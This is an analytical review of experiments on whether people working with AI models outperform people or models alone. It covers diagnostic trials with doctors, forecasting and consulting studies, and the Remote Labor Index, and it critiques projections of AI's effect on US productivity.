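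The conversations suggest that users often lowered the quality of the model's answers by giving it less information than a benchmark would. But users also sometimes noticed mistakes in its reasoning, and Llama made more mistakes for them to notice.

Everyone answered alone first and with help second, so some of the gain might come from practice. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with the people who had to write down their own answer before using the chatbot. These later unaided answers were slightly worse than the first three, which suggests tiredness rather than learning. The check is imperfect because people who expect help may put less effort into a provisional answer, which could hide some learning. Still, people would have to learn remarkably fast for practice on three questions to explain a gain of 16 points.

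The least able users gained the most, partly because they had more room to improve and partly because Llama was not as weak relative to them. Llama was right 39% of the time, which made it weaker than the average participant but stronger than one who would score 30% alone.

Riedl and Weidmann found little sign that people trusted the better model too much. On questions the model alone tended to get wrong, they estimate that users switched from a right answer to a wrong one 10.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 12.9% with Llama. This is only mild evidence against the idea that people catch fewer of a better model's errors, because the figures come from simulations with a statistical model rather than from observed changes of answer. The chatbot also had no name, and nine questions gave users little time to learn how reliable it was.

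### Was Llama really the weaker partner?

Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy the model's answers, partly because help raised accuracy even on questions the model got right in no more than half of its attempts. They estimate that someone with a 50% chance of answering such a question alone would have a 69% chance with help. On questions the model got right more than half the time, the same person's chance would rise to 80%. People who gained a lot on one kind of question also tended to gain a lot on the other.

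Users also followed the model selectively. Among those who answered first, there were 1,395 cases in which only the person or only the model was right. If people had kept their own answer 60% of the time regardless of whether it was right, they would have kept 60% of their right answers and adopted 40% of the model's right answers, for a total of 100%. The actual total was 147%, so people had some ability to tell which answer was better.

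The weakness in this evidence is how it measures the model's ability. These tests use scores from a format in which the model sees a few sample questions and must then reply with a single letter. In a chat, it could work through a problem step by step, which usually makes a large difference in mathematics. Llama may therefore have solved a question in the conversation that it supposedly "could not solve", and the user may have copied its answer. Similarly, someone who kept a right answer may not have resisted bad advice, because the chatbot may have agreed with them.

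Chang and colleagues' results suggest that how a model is tested matters. Letter-only scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points, while scores from free-form answers differed by 10. In mathematics, they found no clear gap between Llama's free-form accuracy and that of its users. If these users gained close to 16 points from its help, Llama was probably more accurate than people working alone, and therefore not a weaker helper on those questions.

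The same problem affects the finding that people using GPT-4o outperformed the model working alone. In free-form answers to the mathematics questions, the model did significantly better alone than people did with its help.

One of Riedl and Weidmann's tests avoids the problem because it uses the free-form scores. On questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone, the two together did 4.6 points better than if they had followed whichever was more accurate (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). This is fairly good evidence that conversation sometimes leads to right answers that neither would have reached alone. But the gain on these hard questions is modest and cannot account for all of the 16 points.

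Researchers could largely settle the question by reading the dataset's 7,336 conversations and recording whether the model gave the right answer in each. If people still did better in conversations where Llama never gave the right answer, the help must have come from something else, such as a useful formula or a mistake that made them think again. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study also questioned their model freely and beat both baselines, but only four people worked on each task.

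What people write to the model may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate users' messages for "theory of mind", meaning attention to what the chatbot knows and what it needs to be told. Telling it "I'm a beginner in physics" would count. People with higher ratings did better with help but not reliably better alone. The link between ratings and performance with help is uncertain because the estimate only just excludes zero, and includes zero under some other statistical assumptions. The link was stronger when the rating ignored greetings and thanks. But people who write this way may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

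### Advice without conversation

To find out whether conversation made the difference, Riedl and Weidmann applied similar methods to an experiment that Bansal, Wu and colleagues published in 2021. Its 1,621 participants either decided whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI system's answer, confidence and explanation but could not ask it anything.

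| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Person with model | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change in people's accuracy where the model was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change in people's accuracy where the model was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

In the book review task, the only one with a weaker helper, people with the system beat both baselines. All the gain came from reviews that the system judged correctly. Across the three tasks, the system was wrong on 23 items, and people with its advice did worse than people alone on each of those items.

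The book-review system still helped overall because it was right on 42 reviews and wrong on eight. By the break-even condition, a system would have had to be right about 63% of the time to do no harm if people had reacted to each piece of advice in the same way. People differed a lot in how readily they followed the advice, so a system near that level would probably help some and harm others.

The lead over both baselines may not hold for other logic questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample from a larger pool, the lead was still about 4 points, but its interval ran from −2.1 to +9.9. The leads on the two sets of reviews held up.

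Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast with ChatBench as a sign that people can gain from conversation even where the model is wrong. That may be true, but in the 2021 experiment "wrong" describes the advice people saw, whereas in ChatBench it describes how the model did on a separate test. The tasks, people and AI systems also differed. Jain and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the form of help matters, because the same assistant, working on the same sentences, misled people when they saw its reasoning and verdict but not when they saw only its evidence.

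### A deliberately flawed forecaster

A helper could also be useful by giving people a structured way to think, even if its own answers are poor. The best-known test of this comes from forecasting. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked 991 people, all of whom had a chatbot, to predict six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

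One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. The model was told to start from similar past events, break the question into parts and weigh the arguments on each side. Another group had the same model, but told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). People's average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the flawed one than in a control group. The difference between the two assistants was not significant.

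The control group did not work alone, so this result does not prove that even bad help beats no help. The group had DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model instructed not to give forecasts, because Schoenegger and colleagues wanted every group to engage with the questions in the same way. They think it unlikely that people would have done better with no model, but acknowledge that their data cannot rule it out. Nobody measured how well people forecast alone, so the experiment measures neither uplift nor complementarity, and it cannot show that the flawed assistant was a weaker helper.

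The next table shows how far each assistant's own forecast was from the truth and the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Number to predict | Good assistant's forecast | Flawed assistant's forecast | Control group's error | Error with good assistant | Error with flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
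| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, accounted for much of the overall result. Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number. The median prediction was about 100,000 times higher among users of the flawed assistant, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Without that question, average error was 41% lower than the control group's among users of the good assistant and 29% lower among users of the flawed one, a significant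 difference between the two assistants (p = 0.024). The researchers had not planned this comparison.

Even the 29% may mislead. People could type any number, and some guesses were wildly wrong. A forecast that is 46% too high is poor, but it is much closer than a guess of ten times the true number, which could explain why the flawed assistant helped so much with the flights. When the researchers used medians, which a few wild guesses barely affect, the result for the flawed assistant reversed. On the five questions other than bitcoin, the error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the flawed one. The flawed assistant apparently prevented some absurd answers but made the typical forecast worse.

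The trial also provides little direct evidence about structured thinking. The good assistant gave better numbers as well as better advice on method, so its users may have gained just by adopting its numbers. The two GPT-4 groups also differed from the control group in two ways, because their model was more capable and would give forecasts. A clearer test would give some people the method without a forecast, others a forecast without the method, and others no model at all.

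Repeating the trial with a current model would probably not test a weaker helper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024. It adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal work.

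Even if Good Judgment is right about superforecasters, the best current systems are probably much better at forecasting than the online workers of 2023. To test whether a weaker model can help a forecaster, researchers would now have to recruit superforecasters working in their usual way or choose a small or old model.

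## When the person with the model does worse than the model

As models become more capable than their users, people can gain a great deal from a model's help and still do worse than the model does alone. This happened to the accountants in the earlier example when they used the better model.

On questions with a right answer, the earlier formula for assisted accuracy gives the person's lead over the model:

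T − a = (1 − a)·q0 − a·(1 − q1)

The first term is the share of questions on which the person corrects the model, and the second is the share on which the model is right but the person ends up wrong. As the model improves, the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. Someone who corrects 45% of the errors of a 70% accurate model can lose 19% of its right answers and still match its accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate and the person corrects 20% of its errors, they can lose only about 2% of its right answers. If the model is 99% accurate and they still correct 20% of its errors, they can lose only one right answer in 500.

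Someone who copies every answer gets the same score as the model, so over-reliance alone cannot put a person below the model. A person scores lower only if they reject or spoil the model's right answers, or fail to get those answers out of it. Correcting the model's wrong answers could make up for these losses, but a person who over-relies on the model accepts those wrong answers instead.

### Two reviews of the evidence

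Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

In experiments where people working alone did better than the system, the two together did better than either alone. Where the system was better, the combination did much worse than the system alone, although people in these experiments also gained the most over working alone (g = 0.74).

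These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of the systems in them were not generative. For a newer review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies of generative AI and extract their results. The agents found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review.

| Person with model compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
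|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Better of person and model | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Better of the two, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | – |
| Better of the two, where the model was better alone | −0.54 | – |
| Better of the two, choosing between options | −0.27 | – |
| Better of the two, creating something | +0.19, not significant | – |

The move from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that the loss is growing. The confidence intervals overlap, and without eight outlying experiments the newer figure is −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the model alone, so most studies of generative AI cannot show whether the person improved on the model. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer the best. Both reviews slightly overstate the loss, because they compare the person and model together with whichever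 scored higher alone, and the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by luck.

The better result for creative tasks in the 2024 review comes from only 34 results and may not last. In the newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and models working separately were about equally good at creative tasks, while models had a clear lead on decisions. People may have done well on creative tasks mainly because the models were not yet ahead. In Merali's second trial, where the strongest models were far ahead, people apparently made strong drafts worse.

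### Doctors who fell short of the model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

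The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may never have seen answers as good as those GPT-4 gave when tested alone, even though their lower scores look like under-reliance. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a refined prompt that included the whole case. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 16 of the 25 who had GPT-4 had used such models less than once a month, if at all. The scoring also favours a model that fills in every part of the form, because a missing item earns nothing. The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped with the final diagnosis alone.

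The result also doesn't hold for all medical work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial from the same period with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about how to manage a patient's care than those without it.

Two later trials of diagnosis found much larger gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and used the same cases and scoring method as Goh and colleagues. A member of the research team showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before answering, while others answered first, then pasted in their answers with the case and received a comparison of their view with the model's.

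Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led the other trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. It tested 58 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed training in using AI. A random half could consult GPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

The last column of the table shows how much of the model's lead over unaided doctors reached the doctors who used it.

| Trial | Doctor alone | Model alone | Doctor with model | Share of the lead |
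|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| Qazi's trial in Pakistan | 43% | about 83% | 71% | about 70% |

Everett and colleagues give the model's score alone as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. They found no significant difference between the model and the doctors who used it, but they graded only 30 of the model's answers, too few to rule out a moderate gap. In the Pakistan study, the model alone did clearly better than the doctors who used it.

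The 11% in the first trial is unusually low. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists seven earlier experiments that measured the person, the AI system and the two together, on tasks such as spotting fake reviews and predicting house prices. The system alone did best in all seven, but its help closed between about 60% and 97% of the gap between the person alone and the system. Those systems showed people a prediction, whereas the doctors had to get an answer by writing prompts. This difference, and the improvement once doctors pasted in whole cases, suggest that much of the original loss happened before the doctors had a good answer to accept. The comparison is not conclusive, because Everett and colleagues also changed the model's instructions and recruited different doctors a year later.

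### People who followed wrong answers

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues with reviews and logic questions, described earlier, tested whether explanations help people notice a system's errors. Some participants saw only the system's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from the review or a short argument for the answer to a logic question. One of the researchers wrote these arguments, including those for wrong answers.

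Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the system's favoured answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by about 5% where the system was wrong, possibly because most people could recognise those errors without help.

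Newer evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved doctors' accuracy in radiology.

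The best-known case of over-reliance in professional work is a trial that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with 758 management consultants. They released the results as a working paper in 2023 and published them in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Harvard Business School's summary, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), reports that on a product-development exercise that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

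The researchers chose a second task because it was beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend a brand strategy. GPT-4 tended to process the numbers correctly but miss a crucial clue in the interviews.

| Consultants on the brand task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting | 60% |

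The consultants who used GPT-4 did worse than those who worked without it, but probably still better than GPT-4 would have done alone, since its own analysis pointed to the wrong conclusion. Many of them would have done better to trust GPT-4 on the first task and ignore it on the second, but they had no obvious way to tell which kind of task they had. A single task chosen because the model fails at it can't show how often such tasks occur in a consultant's work, and newer models may well find the clue.

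Doctors make similar mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who could consult AI suggestions with deliberately inserted errors scored significantly lower than those who could consult error-free ones.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran an AI assistant in the background even when doctors could not see it, to separate over-reliance from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, more than two-thirds of the shared errors would have happened anyway. Doctors still did better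 with help, listing a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it.

### Remedies

One remedy is to divide the work, so that the person does not have the final say on everything. In the newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results relative to both baselines when people and models handled different parts of a task. This was an association across studies, which may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. Jain and colleagues' experiment, which left only the model's uncertain cases to people, is more direct evidence that dividing the work can beat the model alone.

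*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. The trial shows uplift and saved effort, but it can't show complementarity because it had no group in which the software worked alone.

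The evidence for training is weaker than the result from Pakistan suggests. Doctors in both groups had received the training, so the trial doesn't show how much it contributed to their gain from the model. They also had far more room to improve than the American doctors, since they scored only 43% without the model. Similar training did not stop doctors from being misled by inserted errors, and consultants given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting did worse than those given only GPT-4. Training people to get answers from a model may even increase over-reliance if it doesn't also teach them to check those answers.

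Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from asking doctors to commit to an answer before they saw the model's, a step that should in theory preserve independent judgement. Doctors who answered first scored 3 points lower than those who saw the model's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

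The model's second opinion was not fully independent either. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but its analyses seemed to move closer to that answer. Withholding the doctor's answer until the model had finished its own analysis would have tested the remedy more fairly. Even so, doctors who answered first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after seeing the model's analysis, and made them worse in only 12.

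Warnings about doubtful answers have shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

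The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the recommendations would contain serious errors. The rating models might also miss natural errors more often than inserted ones, because strong models tend to make the same mistakes.

### When models do whole jobs

In most of these experiments, people worked through short questions or cases and made the final decision on each. AI agents now attempt whole projects, and the person may see only the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this alone by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

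When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model had reached 41.3%, and three other models in the same table scored 18% to 21%.

Even Fable 5.2 produced worse work than the professional on about 59% of projects. But an agent that usually fails can still save a professional a lot of time. Suppose the professional inspects each finished project and redoes the poor ones, and inspecting a project takes a tenth as long as doing it. With the agent of October 2025, 100 projects would take the professional as long as doing 107.5 from scratch. With Fable 5.2, they would take as long as doing 68.7, a saving of almost a third. Under these assumptions, an agent saves time if it succeeds on more than 10% of projects.

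The saving depends on the professional recognising poor work. If they accept a quarter of the poor projects, about 15% of what reaches the client will be poor. They may also redo good projects, which wastes time and could make the work worse.

With an agent that succeeded 95% of the time, the professional would spend ten projects' worth of work inspecting 100 projects to find the five poor ones, and another five projects' worth redoing them. That would be worthwhile only if a poor project cost the client more than three times as much as doing the project properly. As agents improve, the value of checking every project therefore depends more on how much harm a failure would do. People could still inspect the riskiest projects, or a random sample of the rest.

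The index does not test people and agents together, so it cannot show what a person would add to a project. The projects also come with a written brief, so the index does not test the work of finding out what the client wants. A professional who no longer produces the work may still be needed for that.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

Experiments may measure accuracy on only part of the job. Goh and colleagues argue that their results do not justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight, even though GPT-4 scored much higher than the doctors. Clinicians had already examined the patients, selected the relevant facts and written the summaries that GPT-4 received. A model that reasons well from a good summary may do worse if it has to interview a confused patient.

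People may also do better than the model on the cases that matter most. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases in the Pakistani trial, and these tended to involve warning signs or context the model had missed. An average score gives a missed emergency no more weight than a minor oversight. The 31% probably overstates what doctors could add, because some doctors will outscore the model on a case by chance, and nobody knew in advance which cases those would be. If doctors could learn to recognise such cases, the result would support leaving those decisions to them.

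There are also legal and ethical reasons to keep a person involved. Patients and regulators can hold a named doctor responsible for a decision, whereas Sánchez notes that responsibility for an AI system is spread among its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users. This is a good reason to make someone answerable for the outcome, but a weaker reason to have that person review every answer, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything gives patients little protection.

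Another argument is that people must keep their skills in case the system fails. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the periods before and after, so other changes could explain the decline. If AI caused the decline, working alongside AI would not preserve doctors' skills, and they would need regular practice without it.

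People may also notice when a model stops working well, but finding a general decline in accuracy takes someone who regularly compares its predictions with actual outcomes. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when outside researchers found it could barely distinguish patients who had sepsis from those who did not. Individual doctors can spot a warning that contradicts what they see at the bedside, but staff had not detected the system's poor accuracy in routine use.

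## Predicting how much future models will help

Forecasting uplift requires guessing how much models will improve and how much of that improvement will reach their users. Even the first is hard to guess. On Epoch AI's index of capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Anyone who extended the slower trend would have predicted less than half of the progress that followed.

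The second guess can come from a past trend in time saved, from benchmark scores or from a new trial of each model.

### From a better model to a more productive user

The simplest method is to extend a trend. In Merali's second trial, people took about 8% less time for each year later that their model was released, so a forecaster can assume that next year's models will cut the time by another 8%. This method requires no theory of why people speed up, but it assumes that the users, their tasks and how they work with the model stay much the same.

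Benchmark scores would allow a forecast as soon as a model is finished. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose this for harmful uplift, such as help with making biological weapons, though the method could apply to any task. They would fit an equation to the results of past trials:

U = β1·BM1 + β2·BM2 + … + βn·BMn

Here U is assisted performance divided by the human baseline, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight fitted to the trials. Developers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a danger threshold.

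There are too few trials so far to fit such an equation. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, and only five have a usable ratio. In one by Anthropic, the ratio rose from 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.97 with the newer Opus 4.5, which fits the idea that uplift grows with capability. But Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in Anthropic's evaluation for its release and 1.5 in a later evaluation on the same kind of task, a difference about as large as the one between the two models.

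An equation fitted to one kind of work may also fail on another. Merali's translators got higher grades with models trained on more compute, but the consultants' and analysts' grades stayed flat, so an equation based on the translators would have wrongly predicted better work from them. Hua's developers switched to models that scored 5 to 18 points higher but did not merge detectably more code. Benchmarks built from paid work might better predict how much a model helps, but Epoch AI notes that the tasks in one of them, OpenAI's GDPval, are less realistic because they are self-contained.

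The equation also has no term for the user. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) is a pilot study in which people's general cognitive ability predicted how accurate their forecasts were without AI, but not who succeeded with it. Curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at taking another's perspective mattered more for success with AI. If larger studies confirm this, the same rise in benchmark scores could help one workforce much more than another.

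Testing each new model on people avoids most of these assumptions, but a trial takes months, and a newer model may have replaced the tested one by the time the results are out. METR expects the problems in its trials of programmers to get worse as models improve, because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI drop out.

In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved about 80% of that time. On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, Claude's estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers). This check didn't test Claude's estimates of how much time AI saves. Those estimates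 also leave out the time users spend checking and rewriting outside the chat. The randomised trials that Anthropic cites found smaller savings, of 56% at most.

### Merali's projection for the US economy

Merali extends the 8% trend to a forecast for the whole country, using a method from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025; working paper 2024). The method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one task raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that task's share of total costs. A forecaster can therefore estimate the overall productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them.

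The trial estimated that people with a model earned 81.3% more base pay per minute, and Merali treats this as an equal gain in productivity. If the time per task kept falling by 8% a year, a task would take 66% (0.92^5) of today's time with AI after five more years. People with AI would then be 2.75 times (1.813/0.66) as productive as people without it, a gain of 175%. Merali uses this year-five gain as the average for the decade.

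| Factor | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | left out |
| Gain on each task | 27% | 175% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gain for the economy over ten years | about 0.7% | about 20% |

The larger gain per task makes Merali's result about 6.5 times as high as Acemoglu's, and leaving out the second factor multiplies it by another 4.3. Acemoglu took the 27% from early studies of call-centre work and writing, and assumed that AI would not improve at the tasks it affects. Merali's main criticism of this approach is sound, since models have improved greatly and will probably keep improving.

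Merali leaves out the second factor because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. This is a reasonable objection to the 23%, which comes from research on computer vision systems that were expensive to build for each use. But a firm also has to reorganise its work and train its staff, and Merali's calculation assumes that every exposed task gets the full gain. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Alex Imas, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

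### Productivity gains and cost savings

Acemoglu's method takes cost savings as its input, but Merali enters a productivity gain. The two are nearly equal for small changes but differ widely for large ones. Someone who finishes a one-hour task in 30 minutes is 100% more productive, but the labour cost of the task has fallen by only 50%. Likewise, a productivity gain of 175% is a cost saving of 1 − 1/2.75, or 64%.

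The next table repeats the calculation with Merali's other figures unchanged. Only the first row appears in Merali's paper. The other two are recalculations.

| How the gain on each task enters the formula | Size | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain | 1.75 | 19.9% |
| Logarithm of the productivity gain, ln 2.75 | 1.01 | 11.5% |
| Cost saving | 0.64 | 7.2% |

Merali's 20% gain in the first row is too high for an economy that keeps doing the same mix of tasks. Labour on the exposed tasks makes up 19.9% × 0.57, or 11.3%, of all costs. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by 11.3%, which would let the economy produce only about 13% more for the same money.

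The cost saving is the right figure if the mix of tasks stays the same. If people buy more of whatever gets cheaper, keeping their spending on it constant, the logarithm is a better choice. Anthropic used the logarithm for its national estimate. With Merali's other inputs, a gain of 7–11% over the decade is therefore easier to defend than 20%. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% would reduce the gain to about 2–3%, still several times Acemoglu's result.

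### How solid the inputs are

The 81% is too high an estimate of the time people saved, since average time in the trial fell by about 9%. If we start from 9% instead, tasks in year five would take 60% of the time they take without AI. That would cut costs by 40%, and the national gain would be about 4.5%.

The calculation also counts some of the gain twice, because the 8% trend probably includes part of the one-off benefit of having any model, which the 81% already measures.

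The trend is also imprecise. Its p-value of about 0.04 implies that the yearly fall in time could be between almost nothing and about 15%. Merali's method would then put the national gain between about 10% and 35%.

Other choices make the forecast too low. The 81% is an average over thirteen models going back to Llama 2, so the best current models may save more. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 estimate of which tasks language models could affect, and agents that use software can now do many other tasks. If 40% of tasks were exposed, the version based on cost savings would give about 14% instead of 7%. Merali adds that AI may speed up research, which the method ignores.

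### Ten more years at 8%

Even a precisely estimated trend might not last a decade. Merali attributes more than half of the yearly time saving to training compute, which grew about sixfold a year among the models in the trial. At that rate, models would be trained with about 8,400 times as much compute after five more years and about 70 million times as much after ten. If compute stopped growing and the rest of the trend continued, Merali's formula would give about 13% instead of 20%.

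The trend also comes from tasks of 20 to 60 minutes that people did using a chat window. A model helped much less on tasks that needed other tools, and a job that lasts several days has more steps that need them, as well as meetings and waiting. Imas gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for colleagues to review it. As AI shortens some tasks, the ones it can't shorten take up a larger share of the job's time.

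These details can change a national forecast more than a year of model progress does. Anthropic first estimated that 2025 models could raise annual US productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points if every firm adopted them within ten years. The Decoder reports that the company cut this to 1.0–1.2 points after accounting for tasks at which Claude failed, and to 0.6–0.8 points after accounting for tasks that AI can't speed up.

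Assuming a constant percentage improvement is also wrong if help has thresholds or plateaus, or if the model takes over the whole task. Suppose a professional spends 27 minutes on a memo. If that time fell by 8% a year, it would take 20 years to reach 5 minutes. But if next year's agent can write an acceptable memo alone, and the professional needs only 5 minutes to brief it and check the result, the time falls to 5 minutes in one year. Such jumps are plausible, given how much agents improved on the Remote Labor Index in about a year. Until an agent can write the memo alone, the time saved may barely change, and a trend fitted to those years would not predict the jump.

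### Forecasts that trials later checked

Few predictions of how much a model will help people have been tested in a trial. The best example comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt molecular biology laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

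| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, but they made no detectable difference. Only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But chance does not explain the forecasters' error. If the true success rate with models had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, a result this low would occur well under 1% of the time.

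The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about the laboratory work. They were also far too optimistic about the group without models, so they may have underestimated how much practical skill novices lack.

Developers in METR's first trial erred in the same direction, expecting AI to speed them up when it slowed them down. Yet Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected. People seem to have underestimated how quickly models would improve and overestimated how much the models would help, which suggests that it is harder to predict how much a capable model will help than how capable models will become. Two trials are too few to establish this, and both tested models from 2025.

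After seeing the laboratory results, the forecasters became much more cautious. They predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The first figure is barely above the success rate of novices who had only the internet. It could be much too low if newer models have passed a threshold, for example by reliably working out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

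The executives in the survey that Imas describes also expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, or about 0.5% a year, a prediction that can be checked against later data. Merali's figure of 20% over a decade is equivalent to about 1.8% a year.

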